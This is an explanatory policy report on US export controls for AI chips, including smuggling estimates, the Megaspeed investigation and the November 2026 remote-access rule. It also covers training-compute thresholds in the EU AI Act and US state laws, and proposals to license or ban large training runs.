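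The 2023 limits look much weaker for running models, a use that has become more important since BIS wrote them. Reasoning models such as R1 generate long stretches of text before they answer, and developers improve them by having them attempt huge numbers of problems, which also largely involves generating text. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, even though the license requirement cut sales short. Sales figures do not show how buyers used the chips, and nobody has published figures on the H20's contribution to particular Chinese models comparable to DeepSeek's for the H800.

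A rich buyer could also make up for the H20's slowness by buying more of them. Nearly seven H20s match the processing speed of one H100, and together they have eight times its memory bandwidth. The density limit made this expensive, because the buyer had to pay for seven large dies and the electricity to run them. But until April 2025, no rule limited how many H20s an ordinary Chinese company could order.

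## Smuggling and rented computing power

Chinese companies have used Nvidia's weaker, redesigned chips, but also the stronger ones that the United States wanted to keep from China. Smugglers bring some of the stronger chips into China illegally. Subsidiaries of Chinese companies buy some in other countries, and data centers abroad rent others out over the internet. These purchases and rentals have often been legal.

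### Why the controls miss these chips

Chip smuggling often starts with a sale that needs no license. Before November 2026, an exporter could sell the fastest AI chips to an ordinary company in Singapore or Malaysia without applying to BIS, and no official examined the buyer. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a license, but BIS never enforced it. A limit on chip speed doesn't prevent smuggling either once the chip is on its way to a country that is allowed to have it.

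*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report from the research group C4ADS, traces how restricted Nvidia chips probably reach users in China, using Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records. It describes purchases by Chinese universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

A rule based only on a chip's destination can miss Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries, so BIS also requires a license when the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in China. Companies have been unsure how far this requirement extends, as a later section explains. A Chinese company's subsidiary inside the United States is harder to cover, because nobody exports the chips it buys there. A group of senators asked the Commerce Department on November 12, 2026, to deal with such subsidiaries, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed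 Case* (2026).

Renting computing power was outside the controls because of how BIS interpreted the law. The bureau advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

### How many chips smugglers have moved

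Researchers can't count smuggled chips directly, so they rely on indirect evidence. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Listings that gave a quantity averaged about 1,200 processors for whole servers and 400 for separate cards. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS considered the data patchy and probably unreliable, and sellers may well have exaggerated or advertised the same stock twice.

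Indictments and investigative reporting point to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted to China by the end of 2025. Much smuggling goes undetected, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most useful estimate of the true total, a median of 660,000 with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The bottom of that range would mean that prosecutors and reporters had already found nearly everything, which seems unlikely. At the median, smuggled chips made up about 4% of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's.

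Juniewicz compared customs records in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* and found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap would pay for about 91,000 H200 chips at the roughly $35,000 each that they cost on China's unofficial market. The gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, because the two countries may classify some goods differently and many servers contain no restricted chips. The comparison also leaves out any chips smuggled by other routes.

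*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a higher figure, citing data from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis that show restricted Nvidia chips together drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That could power about 1.2 million H100s, excluding cooling, a number in the upper half of Epoch AI's range. However, SemiAnalysis's figure is more recent and may include newer chips that do more work per watt.

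These estimates are not fully independent, since most researchers rely on the same indictments and news reports. But even the lowest total is large enough to matter. BIS approved 879,868 chips for China in about five months, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. If China had let those chips in, licensing would have supplied more compute than years of smuggling.

China may get more computing power by renting it abroad than by smuggling chips. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts China's remote use of foreign data centers at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.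 Adding a million rented H100-equivalents to Epoch AI's figures would give about 55%, which is reasonably close given that the estimates are for different dates.

### Prosecutions

The Department of Justice (2026) says prosecutors under the second Trump administration have charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations involving billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors.

In one of these cases, a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty. They admitted in October 2025 to their part in exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The following month, prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand and trying to send newer chips.

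In the largest case, from March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to Super Micro, a California server maker, over about $2.5 billion worth of servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia. The prosecutors allege that many of the servers went on to China, and that the group set out dummy servers to deceive inspectors. Super Micro was not charged.

The money in the Texas case would buy about 4,600 H200s at Chinese market prices, under 1% of Epoch AI's median estimate. A few very large schemes probably account for much of the total, so checking the biggest buyers in Southeast Asia may achieve more than looking at every small shipment.

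### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is one of the biggest of those buyers. It bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to press reports that Grunewald cites. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia.

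The US government has confirmed only part of the story. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing signs of possible diversion. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Department of Justice then took over the criminal investigation. Its statement does not say what the agents found and refers to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

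Other claims remain allegations. Press reports say that Megaspeed may have smuggled some of its chips into China and that US officials suspect one of its executives of being a Chinese spy. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the Commerce Department stopped its inquiry after the lawyer intervened. *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes the pause to a Justice Department request instead, and says no charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed had been reported by November 11. Democrats on two House committees asked the Commerce Department for its records by December 1.

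The case shows why the distinction between rental and smuggling matters. Megaspeed committed a crime if it sent its servers to China without a license, but if it kept them in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba, it was using an opening that BIS had left in the rules since 2009. The legality of such rentals is not entirely settled, because BIS's new rule makes assertions about the legality of earlier ones that Morrison Foerster considers contestable.

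### The rule of November 19, 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed the rental loophole with a 132-page rule that took effect the day it was published. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the rule should stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around limits on physical shipments, and that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write.

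The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out two new license requirements. Under one, based on how the chips will be used, an exporter needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere abroad if the exporter has "knowledge" that the center will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. A "significant volume" is more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved.

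Exporters now also need a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting other officials, and may need to if smugglers move elsewhere.

Crossing the fixed threshold of 12,000,000 TPP only triggers a review, in which officials decide case by case whether to allow the arrangement. Case-by-case review is more lenient than the presumption of denial for a Chinese company's own data center in a third country. The difference makes some sense because a cloud company can cut off a customer.

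The license requirement also applies if a data center changes its customers later. A center that bought its chips for local hospitals must get a license before it provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies. Centers that were already above the limit when the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". That threat is strongest against a growing provider that needs more American chips, and weaker against one that already has all the chips it wants.

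Commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people, are exempt if the parties meet reporting and screening conditions. The same chips can train a language model, so whether the exemption applies depends on what the customer runs on them.

### What 12,000,000 TPP can do

An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = about 758 H200s

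The order for 1,000 H200s described in the first section would therefore exceed it. At 40% utilization, 758 H200s perform about 3.0 × 10^17 operations per second:

758 chips × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 0.4 = 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP per second

10^25 FLOP ÷ 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP per second = 3.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 386 days

| Training run | Operations | Time on 758 H200s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | About 4 months |
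| EU threshold | 10^25 | About 386 days |
| Best-known American figure | 10^26 | Over 10 years |

A customer just under the limit could not train one of today's leading models in a useful amount of time, but it could train something like V3 and run existing models for many users. Unless BIS lowers the limit, such a customer will be able to train more capable models as training methods improve.

The allowance is measured in total processing performance (TPP) rather than number of chips, so a buyer can't fit more computing power within it by choosing faster chips. But the rule covers only chips in certain export categories, so chips redesigned to fall outside them, such as the H20, may not count toward the allowance.

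### Splitting orders and knowing the customer

A customer could stay just below the limit at each of several data centers. Ten centers with 750 H200s each would give one company 7,500 chips, and no single center would exceed 12,000,000 TPP.

The rule partly addresses this by counting linked data centers together. Morrison Foerster explains that facilities are linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, even if the connection is only digital. An operator with ten connected sites therefore has one allowance. The clause is suited to controlling large training runs, because sites without fast connections are poor substitutes for a single cluster, and connecting them would tend to bring them under the clause.

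Other work is much easier to split up. A company can answer users' questions, test small models or generate training text at separate sites that never communicate. Unconnected sites belonging to different providers would each have their own allowance, so the clause does little to limit a customer's total compute. To limit that total, BIS would need to add up each customer's rentals across all providers, and providers would have to report their customers to a common register.

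The limit's effect also depends on whether it applies to all customers from the listed countries together or to each one separately. Morrison Foerster describes compute provided to "companies" from those countries, while Wiley describes compute provided to "an entity". If the customers share one limit, ten Chinese start-ups renting 80 H200s each would put a data center over it. If each has its own limit, the center could rent them ten times as much compute in total. Companies can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027.

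The "knowledge" condition is a matter of judgment. US export regulations define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when someone deliberately avoids learning the facts. The rule also requires exporters and data centers to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. But an exporter that asks sensible questions and gets convincing lies has probably not broken the rule.

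In the 1990s, Silicon Graphics accepted a Russian weapons laboratory's account of itself. A chip seller today has even less knowledge of who uses its chips, because the user may be a customer of its customer. The data center's operator knows more, since it signs the contracts and receives the payments. But an operator knows only about its own sites. It may not know that a customer is also renting from nine other companies, or that the customer has linked the sites itself.

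The rule would have applied to Megaspeed's reported business. Even at $50,000 per chip, $4.6 billion would buy 92,000 chips, more than 120 times the 758-chip limit. At that scale an operator could hardly claim not to know it was serving large Chinese companies, and officials would have had to approve the rentals. Customers close to the limit are much harder to police.

### What each instrument can detect

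With a fixed threshold, honest companies know when to ask for permission and prosecutors have a clear test, but the evidence of a violation has to come from somewhere else. A license condition can produce some of that evidence. For example, the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires buyers in China to screen their customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. Such checks depend on records that the buyer keeps, so they work better against customers who deceive an honest data center than against a data center that is part of the scheme.

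As in the 1990s, on-site inspections can establish where the chips are but not how they are used. They also show conditions only on the day of the visit. The dummy servers alleged in the Super Micro case suggest that inspectors need to test the machines as well as count them.

A technical location check can run far more often. A trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

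Maximum distance = (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2) × 300 km

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it must be within 600 kilometers. A reply from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province at almost 2,000 kilometers, would take at least 13 milliseconds. Slow networks can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow reply is only a reason to investigate. The method fails if somebody can copy the chip's key. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built location software that customers can choose to install.

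| Instrument | Smuggled chips | Purchases by subsidiaries | Large rentals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on chip speed | No | No | No |
| Limit on rented TPP | No | No | Only if the provider identifies its customers and reports honestly |
| License with conditions | Sometimes, through intelligence or the buyer's reports | Yes, if officials learn who owns the buyer | Yes, if the provider keeps honest records |
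| On-site inspection | Yes, on the day of the visit | Sometimes, from company records | Rarely |
| Technical location check | Yes, if the chip's key is secure | No | No |

Location checks and rental limits solve different problems. A chip that Megaspeed rented to Alibaba from Singapore would pass every location check, and a limit on rentals would not reveal that a server had been shipped to Shenzhen.

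Congress has considered bills on both problems. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location and would require exporters to tell BIS about any diverted chips they learn of. The changes listed in the summary of BIS's November rule include no such requirement.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit authority over remote use. The November rule controls it only indirectly, by requiring a license to export a chip or change its use abroad, so it appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents from a data center in the United States. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but in December Nanos and colleagues still listed it as upcoming legislation.

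## Training-compute thresholds in current law

Export controls apply to chips and to the people who use them. A few laws apply instead to any model trained with more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), whoever owned the chips. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. California and New York use 10^26, as did a US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

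These laws require notices, safety tests, published documents and incident reports, but none requires a developer to get permission before training a model. In the EU, officials can also restrict a model's sale once it exists.

### What each threshold triggers

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
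| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents; above $500 million in revenue, also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Above $500 million in revenue, publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Tell the government about planned and ongoing training, security measures and test results | October 2023 to January 2025 |

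The EU Act reserves its heaviest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, for example from biological weapons, cyberattacks or a loss of human control. The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for these models, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns that the duties may apply even to models that developers keep in-house.

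SB 53 covers a developer once it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, but several of the law's main duties begin only when the developer releases the model. The law uses fixed numbers to determine which companies it covers and lets those companies decide most of what goes into their safety frameworks, which no official has to approve.

The US order had a second threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data, because such models can be dangerous with much less compute. It also required companies to report very large computing clusters. Epoch AI estimates that the first released model to pass 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, which came out in February 2025, a month after the order ended.

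### Estimating a model's training compute

A developer can multiply its chips' speed by their running time, as the first section explained. It can also work from the model itself:

Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For every token of training text, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the model. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

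6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The model is therefore well above the EU threshold and well below the American one. Meta also reported using 30.84 million H100 hours, which at 40% utilization comes to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 16% more.

For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the parameters used. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, which gives the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP mentioned earlier, a third of the EU threshold. Counting all 671 billion would wrongly give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold.

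The laws also differ in how clearly they define what to count. The US order simply referred to the computing power used to train a model. SB 53 also counts computing power used for later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model) and other material changes by the developer. The EU Act has a recital (a passage that explains the law but is not itself a rule) that counts computing power used for everything meant to improve a model before its release, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Synthetic data is training text that another model has written.

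Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run toward a threshold. In the cases they knew of, fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the total compute and rarely more than 14%, and many companies may fine-tune the same model repeatedly. That argument has weakened since 2024 because developers now put far more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores. xAI's charts for Grok-4, released in July 2025, showed about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for the main run.

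Near the threshold, these additions can decide whether a model is covered. Suppose a developer spends 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP on the main run and 14% of that again on fine-tuning. It also has a 400-billion-parameter model write 2 trillion tokens of training text, at two operations per parameter per token:

| Activity | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Main training run | 8.0 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Synthetic data | 1.6 × 10^24 |
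| Total | 10.7 × 10^24 |

The main training run alone is 20% below the EU threshold, but total training compute is 7% above it. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines allow a 30% margin of error in estimates, so a careful developer could honestly report a figure above or below the threshold.

Outsiders have much less information. When developers publish too little, Epoch AI estimates training compute from a model's test scores, and such estimates are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimates can also depend on close judgments, as with Inflection-2.5. Its developer said it took 40% of GPT-4's compute, or 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI nevertheless lists the model at 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP because it beat an earlier Inflection model that had used that much.

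### The EU's presumption

The EU's AI Act covers models with "high-impact capabilities". It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them, but this presumption does not settle the model's legal status. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. A company planning a very large run may therefore have to give notice before training starts, but it can start without waiting for a reply.

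When it notifies the Commission, the developer can argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument as insufficiently substantiated, the model keeps its classification. The presumption therefore determines who has to make the case, as it does in export licensing.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent experts. It considers the model's size, training data, test results and number of users, among other criteria. One criterion has its own numerical threshold, since the Act presumes that a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU has a high impact on the market. According to the European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*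 (July 30, 2026), the expert panel had only recently held its first meeting.

The current text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), divides the work between rule and judgment as follows:

| Step | Fixed in advance | Left to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption | More than 10^25 FLOP | How to estimate the FLOP |
| Notice | Two weeks | When a developer knows that a planned run will cross the threshold |
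| Rebuttal | Nothing | Whether the developer's arguments are good enough |
| Designation below the threshold | No minimum amount of compute | Whether the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent |
| Request to reconsider a designation | Six months' wait, and new reasons | Whether the reasons justify a change |

The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. That standard rises whenever a company releases a better model, but the 10^25 figure does not. Models just above the threshold were among the world's best in 2023 and are now far behind, so their developers should find the presumption easier to rebut each year. If the Commission never raises the figure, it may have to judge a growing number of rebuttals individually, which would gradually turn the bright-line rule into case-by-case review.

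### How governments can change the numbers

The Commission can change the EU threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, normally within three months. The Act requires the Commission to do so "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, which leaves the timing to the Commission's judgment.

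The Commission has not yet changed the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that, as of July 2025, the Commission planned to brief governments on plans for an update, and that France and Germany wanted a higher figure. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold but not work on the criteria for designating models. Bertuzzi (2026) noted in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update by April 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) amended many other parts of the AI Act but kept the threshold at 10^25.

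In California, the Department of Technology will recommend updates to the definitions in SB 53 every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. New York's threshold is also set by statute. The US order was the easiest to adjust, because it let the Commerce Secretary revise the technical conditions. It was also the easiest to abolish, because a new president could revoke it unilaterally.

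### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds mainly by comparing them with the alternatives. Training compute is known early and tends to rise with a model's capabilities, and a cloud company can check the figure without learning how the model works. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold exempts small developers. Capability tests and risk estimates are better indicators of danger, but they are harder to carry out. The number of users, another possible measure, is unknown until after release.

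*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) would use compute only to select models for closer examination, and would base safety measures on tests of the models' abilities. Other industries set limits on risk itself. US aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing at most once in a billion flight hours. Estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for that, so the paper proposes that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which abilities would create more risk than that and test for them.

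This division of labor makes the threshold's mistakes less harmful. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, the developer only has to pay for a notice and some tests, whereas a ban at the same number would deprive society of the model. It is more serious when a dangerous model falls below the threshold, because a regulator may never look at it. The EU's designation power is meant for such cases, but officials have to notice the model first.

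### Hooker's case against thresholds

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) calls current thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker points out that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. Researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so nobody can tell whether a threshold is in the right place. Some known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private data, already occur in much smaller models.

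Much of Hooker's evidence consists of small models that outperform large ones. Llama-3 8B (8 billion parameters) easily beats Falcon 180B (180 billion). But the laws count operations rather than parameters, and developers often train small models on far more text. By the formula above, Llama-3 8B took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon 180B about 3.8 × 10^24. Falcon is about 22 times larger but used only about five times as much compute. The example still supports Hooker, but the difference in compute is much less striking than the difference in size.

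Hooker would replace the fixed number with one that adjusts automatically to the models released each year, and would combine compute with other measures in an index of risk. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's essay misdescribes both the existing laws and the limited role of thresholds in them. Their reply answers the complaint that compute is a poor measure of danger, since a threshold used as a filter can be crude, but not the complaint that a fixed number may soon select the wrong models.

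### Cheaper training, distillation and run-time computation

Events since 2024 have mostly supported Hooker on this point. DeepSeek's V3 was close to the best models of its day, but its training used only a third of the compute set by the EU threshold, so the presumption did not cover it. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024, with wide uncertainty, that the compute needed to reach a given level of language performance halves about every eight months. If that rate has held since the end of 2023, a result that then took 10^25 FLOP now takes about 4.4 × 10^23. The cluster of 1,000 H200s from the first section could do that much computation in about 13 days.

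Distillation, which trains a smaller model on the output of a stronger one, further reduces the compute needed to train a capable model. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned several small open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its reasoning model R1. One with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests. The EU recital counts the compute used to generate such examples toward the new model's total, but does not mention the much larger amount used to train the stronger model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this gap by covering models distilled from a covered model if the distillation used more than $5 million worth of compute.

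Run-time computation is harder to fit into these laws. A model can often give better answers if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and picks the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra run-time compute could make a model trained below a threshold as powerful as those above it. Without much more research, however, someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times its usual run-time compute might waste most of it. Adding run-time compute to the legal total would make a model's status depend on how people use it, which a developer cannot know when it files a notice.

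Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, but reasoning models, which appeared within months of their paper, weakened it faster. Their narrower claim has held up better. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes the leading models that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI had released by mid-2025, so a regulator using the threshold would have identified the frontier developers. It would have missed the cheaper models close behind, which are often free to download and modify.

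### How many models the thresholds cover

Epoch AI's list contains 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, two of them above 10^26 (Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4). Its newest entries date from mid-2025, so today's total must be higher. The count is rough even for that date, because Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and names 22 more models that are probably below 10^25 but might not be.

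In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast these numbers through 2028. They assumed that the compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, that 30% to 40% of it would go into training models for release, and that developers would divide this training compute between large and small models much as they had since 2017. When they applied the method to 2020–2023, the actual counts fell within its 90% ranges.

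| | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the end of 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| Epoch AI's count, mid-2025 | 33 | 2 |
| Forecast for the end of 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| Forecast for the end of 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| Forecast for the end of 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Linear interpolation between Kumar and Manning's median forecasts gives 34 models above 10^25 and three or four above 10^26 by mid-2025. The first figure almost exactly matches Epoch AI's count, and the second is slightly too high. This is a weak test, because Kumar and Manning used Epoch AI's data and already knew of about 30 models above 10^25 when they published in April. Epoch AI separately projected around 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, which is within Kumar and Manning's range.

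The number of models that the laws cover will differ from these totals. For instance, the EU does not regulate a model offered only in China, but it may regulate a company that heavily modifies someone else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company generally takes on the original developer's duties if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute.

A threshold tied to the largest model so far would keep the workload steadier. Kumar and Manning consider a rule that covers every new model within a factor of ten of the largest one, with the threshold updated every three months. Their median forecast is that the rule would cover 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, with no upward trend.

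However, a single release can raise such a threshold sharply. By Epoch AI's estimates, the largest model at the start of 2025 was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, so the rule would have covered new models above 5.0 × 10^24. Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, would have raised the threshold ninefold at the next update, to 4.6 × 10^25. A new model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have been covered in March but exempt in April, despite being just as dangerous.

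## Proposals to require permission for large training runs

The training-compute laws passed so far let developers start a run of any size without asking permission. Researchers, politicians and company leaders have proposed three ways to change that. A government could require developers to persuade officials to grant a license before any run above a compute threshold. It could ban all training above a threshold. Or it could ban advanced training for now and let officials lift the ban once they have written safety rules.

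### Licenses above a line

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 report by Markus Anderljung and many co-authors, helped to start this discussion, and Schuett and colleagues call it the most relevant source for their own work. The report considers requiring a license to deploy the riskiest general-purpose models widely, and possibly to develop them, as governments already require licenses in aviation and banking. Anderljung's group presented licensing as one option and thought it could be excessive for the models of 2023.

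In September 2023 two US senators, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, proposed that an independent body license companies that develop models like GPT-4. To get a license, a company would need programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment and reporting incidents. Their outline did not include a compute figure.

The senators' 2025 bill, S. 2938, sets a compute threshold but does not require a license. It covers developers who start a training run above 10^26 operations, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. They would have to join an evaluation program at the Energy Department and hand over information about the model's training and design. The bill's text on congress.wiki bars anyone who has not complied from deploying a model, and sets a fine of at least $1 million a day. A developer that supplies everything officials ask for meets these conditions even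 if the tests go badly. According to Congress Docket's summary, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for federal oversight within 360 days that covers licensing and compute monitoring.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how a reporting rule could grow into a license. Developers would first notify the government of planned runs above 10^26 FLOP. As models became more dangerous, regulators would ask for a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those nuclear plant operators submit. Eventually a regulator would have to approve each run, and would refuse unless it was assured that the risks were low enough. It could also decide whether the developer may release the finished model.

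Belfield would enforce this by preventing companies that refuse oversight from accumulating the chips for a frontier run, and by having the government halt any run that broke the rules. Chip sales would therefore depend on how a buyer behaves as a developer, a factor that current export rules barely consider.

### A ban above a line

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, published a draft treaty in November 2025 under the title *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. The draft sorts training runs into bands:

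| Size of run | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed, but inspectors may monitor it |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

Post-training means further training of an existing model. The draft has a separate limit for it because many models are already free to download, and although nobody can stop people from using them, governments may be able to stop large modifications. DeepSeek's work to turn V3 into R1 would have been close to the limit. It cost $294,000, which paid for 147,000 hours on H800 chips at the company's assumed rate of $2 per chip-hour. That is about 2 × 10^23 FLOP at 40% utilization, but this kind of training often runs less efficiently, so the true figure may be lower.

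The draft treaty describes its limit of 10^24 FLOP as slightly below the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, and gives V3 as its example. But V3 took unusually little compute. Grok-3 took about 460 times the limit, and every model on Epoch AI's list of runs above 10^25 FLOP exceeded it at least tenfold, so the treaty would make companies go back to much smaller runs.

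### Bans that officials may lift

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on September 3, 2026, according to Sanders's office, and unveiled it later that month. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar write that the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. A licensing system would then replace the pause. Developers would submit plans before starting work and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

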